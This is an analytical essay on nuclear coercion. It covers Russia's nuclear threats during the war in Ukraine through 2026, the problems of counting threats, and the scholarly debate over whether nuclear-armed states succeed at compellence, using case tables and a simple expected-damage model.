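Ukrainian troops entered the city of Kherson on November 11, 2022, six weeks after Putin had declared it part of Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, attributes the Russian withdrawal to months of Ukrainian attacks on supply lines in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025*. Putin gave up the capital of an annexed region without using a nuclear weapon. But the Russians left in reasonably good order and kept Crimea, so the collapse that American analysts feared most never happened. The withdrawal therefore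 does not show what Putin would have done if Ukraine had trapped and destroyed his army there.

### Kursk, a new doctrine and the bomber bases, 2023–2025

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons. In March he announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Williams and colleagues find these signals much less urgent than those of the previous autumn. Western governments kept sending Ukraine more powerful arms.

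On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and became the first foreign army to hold Russian territory since the Second World War. Zelensky said soon afterward that the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled. Russia fought back with conventional forces, later helped by North Korean troops, and took until spring 2025 to drive most of the Ukrainians out. The incursion stayed in a border district far from Moscow, which fits Avey's view that a nuclear-armed state will tolerate attacks that do not endanger its survival.

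Russia had been reconsidering its nuclear doctrine before Ukraine's incursion into Kursk, and Putin approved a new version in November 2024. The revised text allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that creates "a critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, a lower bar than a threat to the state's existence. It also allows nuclear use in response to reliable warning of a massed attack across the border by aircraft, missiles or drones. Two days after publishing the doctrine, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Minic describes the launch as the culmination of an effort to make Russian threats believable again.

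Russia said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine tested this new doctrine on June 1, 2025. Its security service had hidden short-range drones in cargo trucks near air bases across Russia, including one in the Amur region on the Chinese border. It launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. According to the Ukrainian count in Kritik Bakis, they destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command and control. Russia responded by attacking Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, but made no new round of overt nuclear threats.

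This was a bolder attack on an opponent's nuclear forces than Avey's theory predicts. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and Russia was using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Most of Russia's nuclear arsenal was out of the drones' reach, on submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack did not threaten to disarm Russia.

### The threats of 2026

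Talk of nuclear use increased again in 2026 as peace negotiations stalled. Bloomberg reported on August 26, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports*, that more Russian officials thought Putin might at some point consider tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort. There was no sign of preparations. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center called the risk extremely low, because troops on the battlefield are too dispersed to make good nuclear targets and Russia could still escalate by conventional means.

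In mid-November Putin signed a declaration with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. On November 23, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on the right to use nuclear weapons. He wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). He also wrote that Russia had not yet seen a direct need for one. ISW stressed this qualification and thinks the article was meant to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes on Russia, according to a summary of its assessment on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026).

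On November 26 Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" in its exercises. He also blamed NATO countries for attacks on Russian ships in the Baltic Sea, though Ukraine had just admitted attacking one of them, a cargo vessel in the Gulf of Finland. The day before Polyansky's remarks, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said in an interview that Putin had agreed not to use nuclear weapons and had assured the Americans that he did not intend to, according to *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026). If Kushner's account is right, Putin was privately withdrawing a threat that his officials were still making in public.

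### Counting threats

The best-known tally of Russian nuclear threats, by the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), counted 135 in public statements by top Russian officials between February 24, 2022, and December 17, 2024. Other counts differ widely. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revises Nuclear Doctrine, Blaming West for Tensions* gives 72 statements from February 2022 to June 2024, while Schneider's *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence* cites a survey that found more than 200 threats in 2022 and 2023 alone.

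The totals differ because the compilers counted different things as threats. VOA's *Putin claims Russia is not engaged in nuclear saber-rattling* (2024) includes vague talk of a "nuclear apocalypse" from Medvedev, who cannot order a launch. It also reports that Putin promised in February 2023 to "nuke Germany" if Berlin sent Leopard tanks. Putin actually said that Russia had the means to respond and would not stop at armored vehicles, which is menacing but does not mention nuclear weapons.

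Counting threats also gives every statement equal weight. VOA attributes five threats to Putin in 2022, nine in 2023 and thirteen in 2024, so by this measure the danger was lowest in 2022, when American intelligence agencies were most worried.

Perkovich prefers to judge how serious each episode was. He calls a reminder that a country has nuclear weapons an "allusion", and a change in its forces that others are meant to notice a "gesture". Neither amounts to preparing an attack. He asks four questions about statements. Below are rough answers for two episodes in 2022, based on public evidence.

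| Question | February 27, 2022 | September–October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the leader who can order a launch make the statement? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a clear demand? | No, only complaints about sanctions and statements | Partly, a warning not to threaten Russia's territory |
| Did Russia's losses meet its stated conditions for nuclear use? | No | Only if losing annexed land endangered the state |
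| Did Russia need to act at once? | No | Arguably, since its front was giving way |

Perkovich asks five more questions about physical actions. An action is more alarming if it is secret, hard to detect and rare, if it involves nuclear weapons, and if it looks more like preparing an attack than protecting forces from one. Putin announced the February alert himself, and Perkovich classes it as an allusion with a gesture. In the autumn, American intelligence intercepted Russian military communications, and Perkovich has heard hints that it also saw signs that Russia may have been preparing short-range nuclear weapons. He considers the autumn episode the only serious Russian nuclear threat of the war among the 135 that VOA counted.

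Perkovich's criteria are better than a tally for judging the danger of an attack, but outsiders often cannot apply them because the decisive evidence is secret. They are less useful for judging coercion, because an empty remark on television can frighten a parliament that is about to vote on sending tanks, and secret preparations cannot frighten an opponent who is unaware of them. He deliberately leaves aside how the targets reacted.

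### Were the threats bluffs?

Many commentators think Russia's nuclear threats are empty. *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, an essay on Russia's nuclear rhetoric, argues that NATO should treat them as such and support Ukraine more firmly. Western governments sent tanks, and Ukraine retook Kherson, invaded Kursk and burned Russian strategic bombers, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. By early December 2026, the Latvian newspaper site nra.lv was calling the threats predictable and banal in *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026).

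Others think the threats worked on the West even if Russia never meant to carry them out. Idarand (2025), in *For as Long as It Works*, argues that Western governments set red lines for themselves and hesitated over what to send, and that Ukraine suffered for their caution. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service makes much the same argument in *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, thinks the threats constrained American aid under Biden but had lost their force by late 2025.

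Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, describes how the United States cautiously increased its support for Ukraine. Washington would send a somewhat more powerful weapon, or relax a restriction on its use, and then watch how Moscow reacted. If Russia responded only with words, Washington took another step. This gradually showed that many Russian warnings were empty, but it also gave Russia time to adapt to each new weapon before the next arrived.

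The lack of a nuclear response does not prove that the caution was unnecessary, because Russia was reacting to a long series of small steps. Nobody knows how it would have reacted if the West had sent all the weapons at once in the spring of 2022. Fear of nuclear weapons was also only one cause of the delay. Governments had limited stocks and had to train crews, and they wanted to avoid even a conventional war with Russia. Chyba finds this last concern hard to separate from the nuclear one, because a conventional war could turn nuclear.

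Whether Russia seriously considered using nuclear weapons in October 2022 is harder to settle. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" of tactical nuclear use, according to *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*. *The New York Times* reported that Russian military leaders had discussed when they might use nuclear weapons, but that Putin had not taken part. Podvig considers it uncertain whether Russia was contemplating nuclear use at all.

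*What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) gives the American estimate as "fifty percent or higher". In Perkovich's version, the estimate applied only if the Russian front collapsed, so it is easy to misread as the overall risk. If the chance of such a collapse had been one in five, a 50 percent estimate would have meant about a 10 percent risk of nuclear war from that cause, which is still extraordinarily high.

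It is also unclear why Russia held back. Kritik Bakis credits advice from Putin's own generals and pressure from China, India and probably Washington. Minic's evidence suggests a practical obstacle as well. Ukraine's air defenses were shooting down about 83 percent of Russian missiles on an average day, so a single nuclear missile fired as a demonstration might not have reached its target. Kühn (2025) concludes in *The Fall Crisis of 2022* that, without verifiable evidence, all the major theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons can partly explain the episode.

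### Ukraine refused, while its supporters held back

In August 2026 Ukraine was still flatly refusing to hand over the Donbas, the eastern area Russia most wanted, according to Meduza's *Five years of war have narrowed to two cities* (2026). Ukrainian forces were counterattacking that month and liberated at least 130 square kilometers, as estimated in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). Ukraine has made one large concession. Since 2025 it has been willing to accept the current front line in a ceasefire, according to *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* (2026), a commentary on the Ukrainian site ZAXID.NET. But years of conventional fighting are enough to explain that offer, and it falls short of Russia's demands.

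Russia wanted Ukraine to give up its own land and people, but it asked much less of NATO. NATO governments lost little by staying out of the war, and they could do so without appearing to give in, since most had never planned to fight. Sending weapons more slowly was also easy for them, because Ukrainians suffered most of the harm.

Ukraine also had little assurance that yielding would make it safe. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014. Meduza notes that even in the negotiations over the Donbas, the Kremlin never officially confirmed that it would limit its claims to Donetsk and Luhansk. UN investigators have documented systematic torture in the areas Russia occupies. In the first section's terms, *C* was very large for Ukraine, and the danger after compliance was high.

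Nuclear-armed governments that could have retaliated in kind were more cautious than Ukraine, which could not. The difference in what Russia asked of them explains this better than the likelihood of attack, since a Russian nuclear strike was always more likely to hit Ukraine than a NATO member. Fear also restrained Russia, which has avoided openly attacking arms shipments until they leave NATO territory.

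Moscow seems to believe it can influence the governments that support Ukraine. In late 2025, it was combining nuclear threats with economic offers to win concessions from Washington, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 20, 2025* (2025). ISW's interpretation of an article by Medvedev a year later suggests that Russia was still trying to stop Ukrainian strikes by frightening those governments.

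## What the counts of cases show, and why scholars disagree about them

Perkovich finds only one serious Russian nuclear threat among the 135 that Voice of America counted. Scholars who study the whole nuclear age also disagree because they count very different events. Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands that states backed with any kind of military threat, and find that having nuclear weapons did not help those demands succeed. Others count crises that nuclear-armed states won, and find that having nuclear weapons helped. Downes and Glaser count only threats that involved nuclear weapons, which have been very rare.

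### Demands by nuclear-armed states

Sechser and Fuhrmann's main evidence is Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. States sometimes made a demand jointly, so the 210 threats involve 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 to 51 of these pairs, depending on the count. The dataset leaves out demands by states already at war, so it does not include the demands made on Japan in 1945.

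*Standoffs* reports that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for all other threats. The 33 percent includes threats by one nuclear-armed state against another, although some reviewers, including Perkovich, give it as the rate for states without nuclear weapons.

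Raw rates can mislead if nuclear-armed states face harder or easier cases than other states, so Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a statistical model that adjusts for conventional strength, past conflict between the two states, the kind of issue in dispute, and whether the challenger mobilized or displayed its forces. In the model, having nuclear weapons lowers a challenger's predicted chance of success from 41 to 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the target has no nuclear weapons, the predicted chance is 24 percent for a nuclear-armed challenger and 40 percent for a non-nuclear one. Sechser and Fuhrmann also tried comparing the sizes of the two states' arsenals, and counting a threat as successful if the challenger used a little force or the target complied only in part. None of these changes revealed a nuclear advantage.

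The chapter lists every success and failure by a nuclear-armed state, so cases of monopoly can be counted separately from cases of superiority. Targets without nuclear weapons backed down in seven of 44 cases, and targets with fewer nuclear weapons than the challenger backed down in three of seven. The three were Britain over Suez and the Soviet Union twice over Cuba, in 1962 and in 1970, when Washington objected to a submarine base there. Seven cases are far too few to show that superiority works better than monopoly, especially since Britain had other reasons to leave Suez.

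The seven successes under monopoly came from only five crises. The Bosnian Serbs' withdrawal of heavy artillery from Sarajevo in 1994 counts three times because the United States, Britain and France all demanded it. The other four successes were against France over Suez, the Dominican Republic in 1961, Haiti in 1994 and Iraq, which readmitted weapons inspectors in 1997. Only France received anything like a nuclear threat, and it had other reasons to comply. The dataset therefore contains no convincing case of a nuclear threat compelling a state without nuclear weapons.

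Some of the failures are also weak evidence about nuclear threats. Six were South African demands that neighboring countries stop helping the African National Congress, and South Africa kept its few bombs secret until 1993. Leaving those six out raises the success rate under nuclear monopoly only from 16 to 18 percent.

In a second test, Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including those in which no one had made an explicit threat. By Perkovich's account, states with nuclear weapons won concessions in negotiations 35 percent of the time, and states without them 36 percent. He also reports that 70 percent of the 23 military confrontations over territory involving nuclear-armed states since 1945 produced no major territorial gain. These figures compare states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, so they provide little evidence about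 monopoly or superiority in particular.

### Comparing only threats since 1945

All the nuclear-armed challengers in the dataset made their threats after 1945, but many challengers without nuclear weapons made theirs earlier. Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger, writing for Good Authority, compared only the threats made after 1945. Challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts (23 percent), and nuclear-armed challengers in 10 of 49 (20 percent).

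Most of the gap between 20 and 32 percent therefore comes from the earlier period. The totals imply that about 37 percent of threats succeeded before the nuclear age, which included the years when Hitler and Stalin were taking territory from weak neighbors. The disadvantage under monopoly also shrinks, because its success rate of 16 percent (seven of 44 attempts) is compared with 23 percent rather than 33.

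Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that cases from before 1945 are useful because they show how often compellence works without nuclear weapons, and they say their findings are similar when those cases are excluded. That is true of their central claim, that nuclear weapons do not help states compel others. But the popular version of the finding, that nuclear-armed states do markedly worse, depends heavily on the pre-1945 cases.

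Even the central claim is weaker than it sounds. In H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable on the book, Kyle Beardsley points out that ordinary statistical tests can fail to find an effect but cannot show that there is none. By a rough calculation that treats each threat since 1945 as an independent case, the data are consistent with nuclear-armed states succeeding anywhere from 18 percentage points less often to 12 points more often than other states. An advantage of 12 points would be large, since other states succeed only 23 percent of the time.

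Kroenig, Noel and Krieger think the success rate per threat is the wrong measure. They count every opportunity a state had to threaten another, and find that nuclear-armed states succeeded about once in 5,000 opportunities and other states about once in 69,000. By this measure, nuclear-armed states were about 14 times as successful. But all of that advantage comes from making more threats. Nuclear-armed states made a threat about once in 1,000 opportunities, about 16 times as often as other states, and each threat was slightly less likely to work.

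When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other causes of crises, they found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other states to make compellent threats. The critics conclude that nuclear weapons embolden states to make threats, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also had powerful conventional forces and global interests, so they would probably have made many threats without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that challengers with a nuclear monopoly displayed or mobilized their forces in 75 percent of cases, the same share as other challengers.

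The critics conclude that nuclear-armed states have never even tried to compel an opponent with a larger arsenal. They count all 49 threats by nuclear-armed states as threats from a position of superiority, but in 42 of them the target had no nuclear weapons, so most of their evidence is about monopoly. Their conclusion also depends on which crises are in the dataset. The 49 threats don't include the crises of 1958 and 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin although the United States had many more nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser count both crises as nuclear compellence.

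### Counting crises won

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the bomb*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that a nuclear-armed state was more likely to prevail when its opponent had no nuclear weapons, and that such crises were shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. This finding about monopoly seems to contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann directly. Kroenig (2013) studied superiority, using 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them tended to win.

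A state can win a crisis without getting its target to meet a demand. It can win by force, as in Kuwait, or by deterrence, standing firm until its opponent drops its own demand. A nuclear-armed state could win many crises by deterrence without ever compelling anyone.

Some crises in these studies involved no coercion between the two states. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Beardsley and Asal's source, the International Crisis Behavior dataset, lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, so a study of nuclear rivals can count it as a win for one over the other. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 percent of the cases in that dataset contain no coercive threat.

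Both sides could still be right. *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?*, a 2014 comment from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general, because threats to use them are hard to believe. But in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, where the risk of nuclear war is higher, a larger arsenal may matter more.

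Later work has narrowed the claim about superiority. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find that the stronger side has an advantage only when the two arsenals are of similar size. When one is far larger, they argue, the weaker state usually gives in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the states that do enter crises are the hardest to coerce. *Threading the Needle* (2025) also gives superiority a limited role and argues that one nuclear-armed state can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. Neither paper tests cases in which the target has no nuclear weapons.

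### Only ten nuclear compellent threats

None of these datasets is a test of whether nuclear threats work, because most of their cases contain no nuclear threat. In a January 2024 draft of their June 2026 article, Downes and Glaser found that only six of the fifty threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser's data involved a nuclear threat. The share was 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's cases and 17 percent in Kroenig's.

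Sechser and Fuhrmann knew this and included the other threats on purpose, to test the common belief that nuclear weapons influence a dispute even when nobody mentions them. The American strategist Paul Nitze expressed this belief in 1956 when he wrote that the mere existence of nuclear weapons would affect all future wars. If he was right, American demands on Haiti or Iraq should have worked better because the United States had nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, objected that very few overt nuclear threats are on record. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in H-Diplo/ISSF that they knew of no theory in which nuclear coercion works only if the coercer threatens explicitly.

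Downes and Glaser ask a narrower question, so they count only cases with both a compellent demand and a nuclear threat. They list twenty well-known cases that do not qualify. In the 1954 crisis over Dien Bien Phu, a besieged French base in Vietnam, the United States made neither a demand nor a nuclear threat. Most of the other cases lacked one of the two, or the threat was meant to deter. In two cases, a government used nuclear signals to draw in a third country, as Pakistan reportedly did with the United States in 1990.

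That leaves ten nuclear compellent threats in nine cases, since the Soviet Union threatened China twice in 1969. Three succeeded, which gives their figure of 30 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own case studies cover nineteen episodes, but Downes and Glaser think only about half a dozen involved nuclear compellence.

### How selection can hide successful coercion

A selection effect arises when the targets most likely to give in do so before anyone records a crisis. The recorded cases then mostly involve determined opponents, which makes nuclear weapons look less useful than they are.

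Suppose a state has disputes with 100 others, of which 60 care little about the issue and 40 care a great deal. Without nuclear weapons, it has to threaten all of them, and 34 give in. If it is known to have nuclear weapons, 50 of the 60 that care little concede quietly because they expect a threat. The state then threatens the remaining 50, most of which care a great deal, and 10 give in.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
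|---|---|---|
| Concede before any threat | 0 | 50 |
| Receive a threat | 100 | 50 |
| Give in to the threat | 34 | 10 |
| Success rate a researcher would see | 34% | 20% |
| All concessions | 34 | 60 |

A researcher who saw only the threats would conclude that nuclear weapons had made the state less persuasive, even though it gained 26 more concessions because of them. These numbers are invented, but they produce success rates close to the real ones in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. The observed rates alone therefore cannot rule out a large nuclear advantage.

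Scholars disagree about whether such quiet concessions happen. Fanlo and Sukin think they do, but Downes and Glaser doubt it, at least for concessions to nuclear threats. They argue that nobody would expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, and that a major concession would be hard to hide. A target also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still give in.

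They also reject other scholars' argument that a state can win concessions just by acquiring nuclear weapons. Three of the four examples are concessions by allies. The fourth is Washington's opening to China after China got the bomb, but the United States also wanted to isolate the Soviet Union.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for selection effects in several ways. If nuclear-armed states made threats only over the most difficult issues, their demands should have concerned territory or a government's leadership more often than other states' demands did. The share was lower, at 51 percent against 72 percent. They also looked at disputes that were already under way when one side acquired nuclear weapons, because any later concession would be visible in a dispute already on record. They told H-Diplo/ISSF that no single check settles the matter, but that together the checks make hidden successes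 less likely.

Beardsley raises another possibility, that states which struggle at coercion, or want more than others, are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Those traits, rather than the limits of the weapons, would then explain their poor record. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that most of these states, including China, wanted the bomb because they feared nuclear blackmail. This does not fully answer the objection, because a state that is vulnerable to threats may also be bad at making them.

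### Anticipated and surprise threats

Downes and Glaser use selection effects to explain why some nuclear threats succeed and others fail. They distinguish threats that the target could anticipate from threats that surprised it.

A government that sees a nuclear threat coming can back down before it arrives, when it receives the demand, when armies mobilize or when fighting begins. If it cares little about the issue or is very weak, it will probably do so. A government that is still resisting when the nuclear threat arrives has already considered its opponent's arsenal and decided to go on, so the size of the arsenal no longer helps to predict who will give in. The outcome depends instead on new information, such as the Soviet inquiries in August 1969 that persuaded Chinese leaders they might really be attacked.

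A surprise threat is different because the target has not taken nuclear weapons into account. It may not know that they exist, as in Japan in 1945, or it may have thought them irrelevant to the dispute. Targets that would have conceded early are therefore still in the crisis when the threat is made, so a large nuclear advantage should produce more successes. If the 100 states in the example above learned about the nuclear weapons only from the threat, the 50 quiet concessions would become visible, and the success rate would be 60 percent instead of 20 percent.

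The table shows how the ten threats fit this theory. The nuclear balance is the threatening state's position relative to its target.

| Threat | Nuclear balance | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Japan, 1945 | Monopoly | Surprise | Success |
| Soviet Union to Britain and France, 1956 | Superiority over Britain, monopoly over France | Surprise | Failure |
| Soviet Union to the Western powers over Berlin, 1958 | Inferior to the United States | Anticipated | Failure |
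| Soviet Union to the Western powers over Berlin, 1961 | Inferior to the United States | Anticipated | Failure |
| United States to the Soviet Union over Cuba, 1962 | Superiority | Surprise, then anticipated | Success |
| Soviet Union to China, June 1969 | Superiority | Anticipated | Failure |
| Soviet Union to China, August 1969 | Superiority | Anticipated | Success |
| United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam, October 1969 | Superiority over the Soviet Union, monopoly over North Vietnam | Anticipated | Failure |
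| United States to Egypt, 1973 | Monopoly | Surprise | Failure |
| India to Pakistan, 2001–2002 | Both had nuclear weapons | Anticipated | Failure |

Two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the six anticipated ones. This fits the theory's prediction but is weak evidence for it. If the three successes were distributed at random among the ten threats, there would be a one-in-three chance that at least two of them were surprise threats.

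The two surprise threats that failed are also poor tests. The Soviet Union took little part in the Suez crisis until it sent its letters. The threat to Egypt, late in the 1973 war, was only a veiled warning about what might happen if the two great nuclear powers confronted each other on Egyptian soil. Downes and Glaser include it as a borderline case and doubt that it influenced Sadat.

Some cases could be classed as either anticipated or surprise threats. Downes and Glaser use China in 1969 as their main example of an anticipated threat, because Mao kept resisting after the first Soviet threat in June. But they also say that when Mao ordered the attack on Zhenbao, he probably either gave no thought to Soviet nuclear weapons or thought the chance of nuclear escalation was close to zero. That makes him sound more like a leader whom a nuclear threat could surprise. Their explanation of why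 Beijing changed its mind in August is persuasive under either label, but the labels are too flexible for a count of successes to test the theory.

### Cuba in 1962 as a coded success

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known success in these studies, and the hardest to interpret. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a success because the Soviet Union removed its missiles without the United States having to attack. They define success without considering what the challenger gives in return, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser also count the case as a success, but say that in a sense each leader compelled the other.

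Beardsley argues that the result depends on when the crisis is taken to begin. If it begins before the missiles went to Cuba, the Soviet Union is the challenger, and it used a nuclear deployment to get American missiles out of Turkey and a promise of safety for Fidel Castro's government. On that reading, the state with fewer nuclear weapons compelled the state with more.

The American nuclear alert also did not cause Khrushchev's decision to give up the missiles. He had decided by October 25, before he learned that American forces had moved to DEFCON-2. Downes and Glaser think he did so because he expected an American invasion of Cuba, which he believed would lead to nuclear war. After he learned of the alert, he asked only for a promise not to invade. When more time passed without an attack, he added the demand about Turkey. The alert may have made him less ambitious for a day or so.

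It is even less clear that American superiority produced the result. Downes and Glaser think Kennedy's fear of what a nuclear war would do to the United States largely canceled out the American advantage. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, go further and say that Kennedy came to see superiority as useless. They accuse its supporters of confusing deterrence with compellence. Cuba is a poor guide to monopoly anyway, because both leaders had to worry about nuclear retaliation.

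### How far the numbers can go

With only ten cases, one disputed judgment changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann regard China's return to talks in 1969 as a very minor success. Someone who rejects that case and attributes Japan's surrender to the Soviet invasion would count one success in ten, while someone who accepts both and thinks Bulganin's letters also worked would count four. Even if every judgment is right, three successes in ten cases give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the true success rate. That calculation assumes that the cases are independent and of the same kind, which they plainly are not.

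A few cases can still disprove an absolute claim. Sechser and Fuhrmann write at one point that "Nuclear blackmail does not work", but the case of China in 1969 shows that it sometimes does. As Reiter noted, elsewhere in their book they make the milder claim that it rarely works, which fits the evidence much better.

In the larger dataset, a target without nuclear weapons did not fully comply with a nuclear-armed challenger's demand before the challenger used force in 37 of 44 cases. Allowing for chance, the true success rate for demands like these is probably below about 30 percent. So having nuclear weapons when the target has none is not enough to make most open demands succeed. These figures cannot show how many targets gave in before anyone made a demand, or how targets would have responded to a serious threat of nuclear attack.

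Very few governments without nuclear weapons have ever received a nuclear threat. Leaving aside the Berlin crises, in which France sided with the United States and Britain, Downes and Glaser's list contains four: Japan, France, North Vietnam and Egypt. Only Japan gave in because of the threat, and the United States had already destroyed one of its cities with an atomic bomb.

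## Why a threat of overwhelming force is hard to believe when little is at stake

A version of the first section's calculation helps to explain why nuclear threats against states without the bomb have so rarely worked. Let *D* be the damage from an attack (*H* in the first section) and *S* the value of what the threatener demands. As before, *p* is the chance of attack, as the target sees it, if it refuses, and *q* is the chance if it complies. The target complies if

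(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *S*

Nobody has fitted this illustration to real crises. It represents a government as one person who considers a 1 percent chance of disaster exactly one hundredth as bad as the disaster itself. Real leaders may ignore such a small chance or be preoccupied with it.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of damage. The demand is worth 20 units in the first three rows of the table and almost 1,000 in the last.

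| *p* | *q* | *S* | (*p* − *q*) × *D* | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| 5% | 0% | 20 | 50 | Comply |
| 5% | 4% | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| 50% | 0% | 900 | 500 | Refuse |

A huge *D* seems to favor the threatener. When the demand is worth 20, the target should give in as soon as *p* exceeds *q* by more than 2 percentage points. *Standoffs* describes the resulting common belief that hardly anything short of a nation's survival is worth suffering a nuclear attack, so a nuclear-armed state's demands should be far more likely to succeed. If a target refuses anyway, *p* is very small, *q* is nearly as large as *p*, or *S* is much larger than it looks.

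A more destructive threat can be less effective if the target is less likely to believe it. If conventional bombing would do 100 units of damage and the target thinks it is 50 percent likely, the expected damage is 50, enough to win a concession worth 20. A nuclear attack would do 1,000 units of damage, but if the target thinks it is only 1 percent likely, the expected damage is 10, too little to win the same concession.

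Japan gave up a great deal in August 1945, but after Hiroshima its leaders could be almost certain that the United States would carry out its threat. North Vietnam refused Nixon's demands in 1969 because the reunification of the country was at stake, and his discreet nuclear alert did little to make his threat more believable.

### Why the target doubts the attack

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that compellent threats work better when the threatener can seize what it wants, and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. If the threatener's army can capture an island, the owner has little reason to refuse to give it up, since it would lose the island anyway. An atomic bomb can only devastate the island or hurt the owner elsewhere. In 1968 a nuclear strike on North Korea would not have freed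 the crew of the *Pueblo*, and might have killed them. The target knows that once it has refused, a nuclear attack may gain the threatener little more than a reputation for carrying out its threats.

Nuclear-armed states tend to have strong conventional forces. Downes and Glaser point out that if those forces can achieve the goal more directly and with less risk, the target has less reason to expect a nuclear attack. The target may still fear a conventional attack, but then the nuclear threat adds little. A nuclear threat is more believable when the state making it is losing on the battlefield, which is one reason American officials worried most about Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022.

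The nuclear taboo lowers *p* because using nuclear weapons would harm the threatener too. Allies might distance themselves, trading partners might impose sanctions, and other countries might build bombs of their own. The threatener's leaders need not share the moral belief behind the taboo, as long as they expect other governments to act on it. Suppose these reactions would do the threatener 500 units of harm and the demand is worth 20 to it. If it attacked after a refusal, it would lose far more than the demand is worth. If an invader were about to destroy the state, its leaders might accept the same loss with little hesitation. The expected harm also varies with circumstances. Truman faced no taboo in 1945, and a government already under heavy sanctions may think it has less to lose.

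The threatener tends to have less at stake than the target, and its own survival is rarely in danger when it demands something new. Downes and Glaser distinguish between how much the threatener cares relative to the target and how much it cares in absolute terms. Even if a state badly wants a minor concession that the target hardly values, it may still seem to be bluffing if it threatens nuclear war.

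Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could work if the stakes were extremely high, if conventional forces were too weak for the task, or if using nuclear weapons had much milder consequences for the user, but they consider such conditions exceedingly rare. Downes and Glaser agree, but answer that these are the conditions in which leaders are likely to make nuclear threats, and that some of those threats should succeed. On this view, a low *p* better explains why nuclear threats are so uncommon than why most of the ten on their list failed.

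In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) argues that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational, and he lists four ways to make them more believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, as it could with an automatic launch system. It can stake something it will lose if it backs down, as a president stakes a reputation by issuing a public warning. It can make the victim unsure what would be rational. Or it can appear irrational, as Nixon tried to do. Ellsberg thought Hitler succeeded in appearing irrational because he actually was.

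### Why complying may not bring safety

The target also has to believe that complying will prevent the attack. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable make the promise not to punish a target that complies less believable. Pauly counts about thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in the American national security strategies published since 1987.

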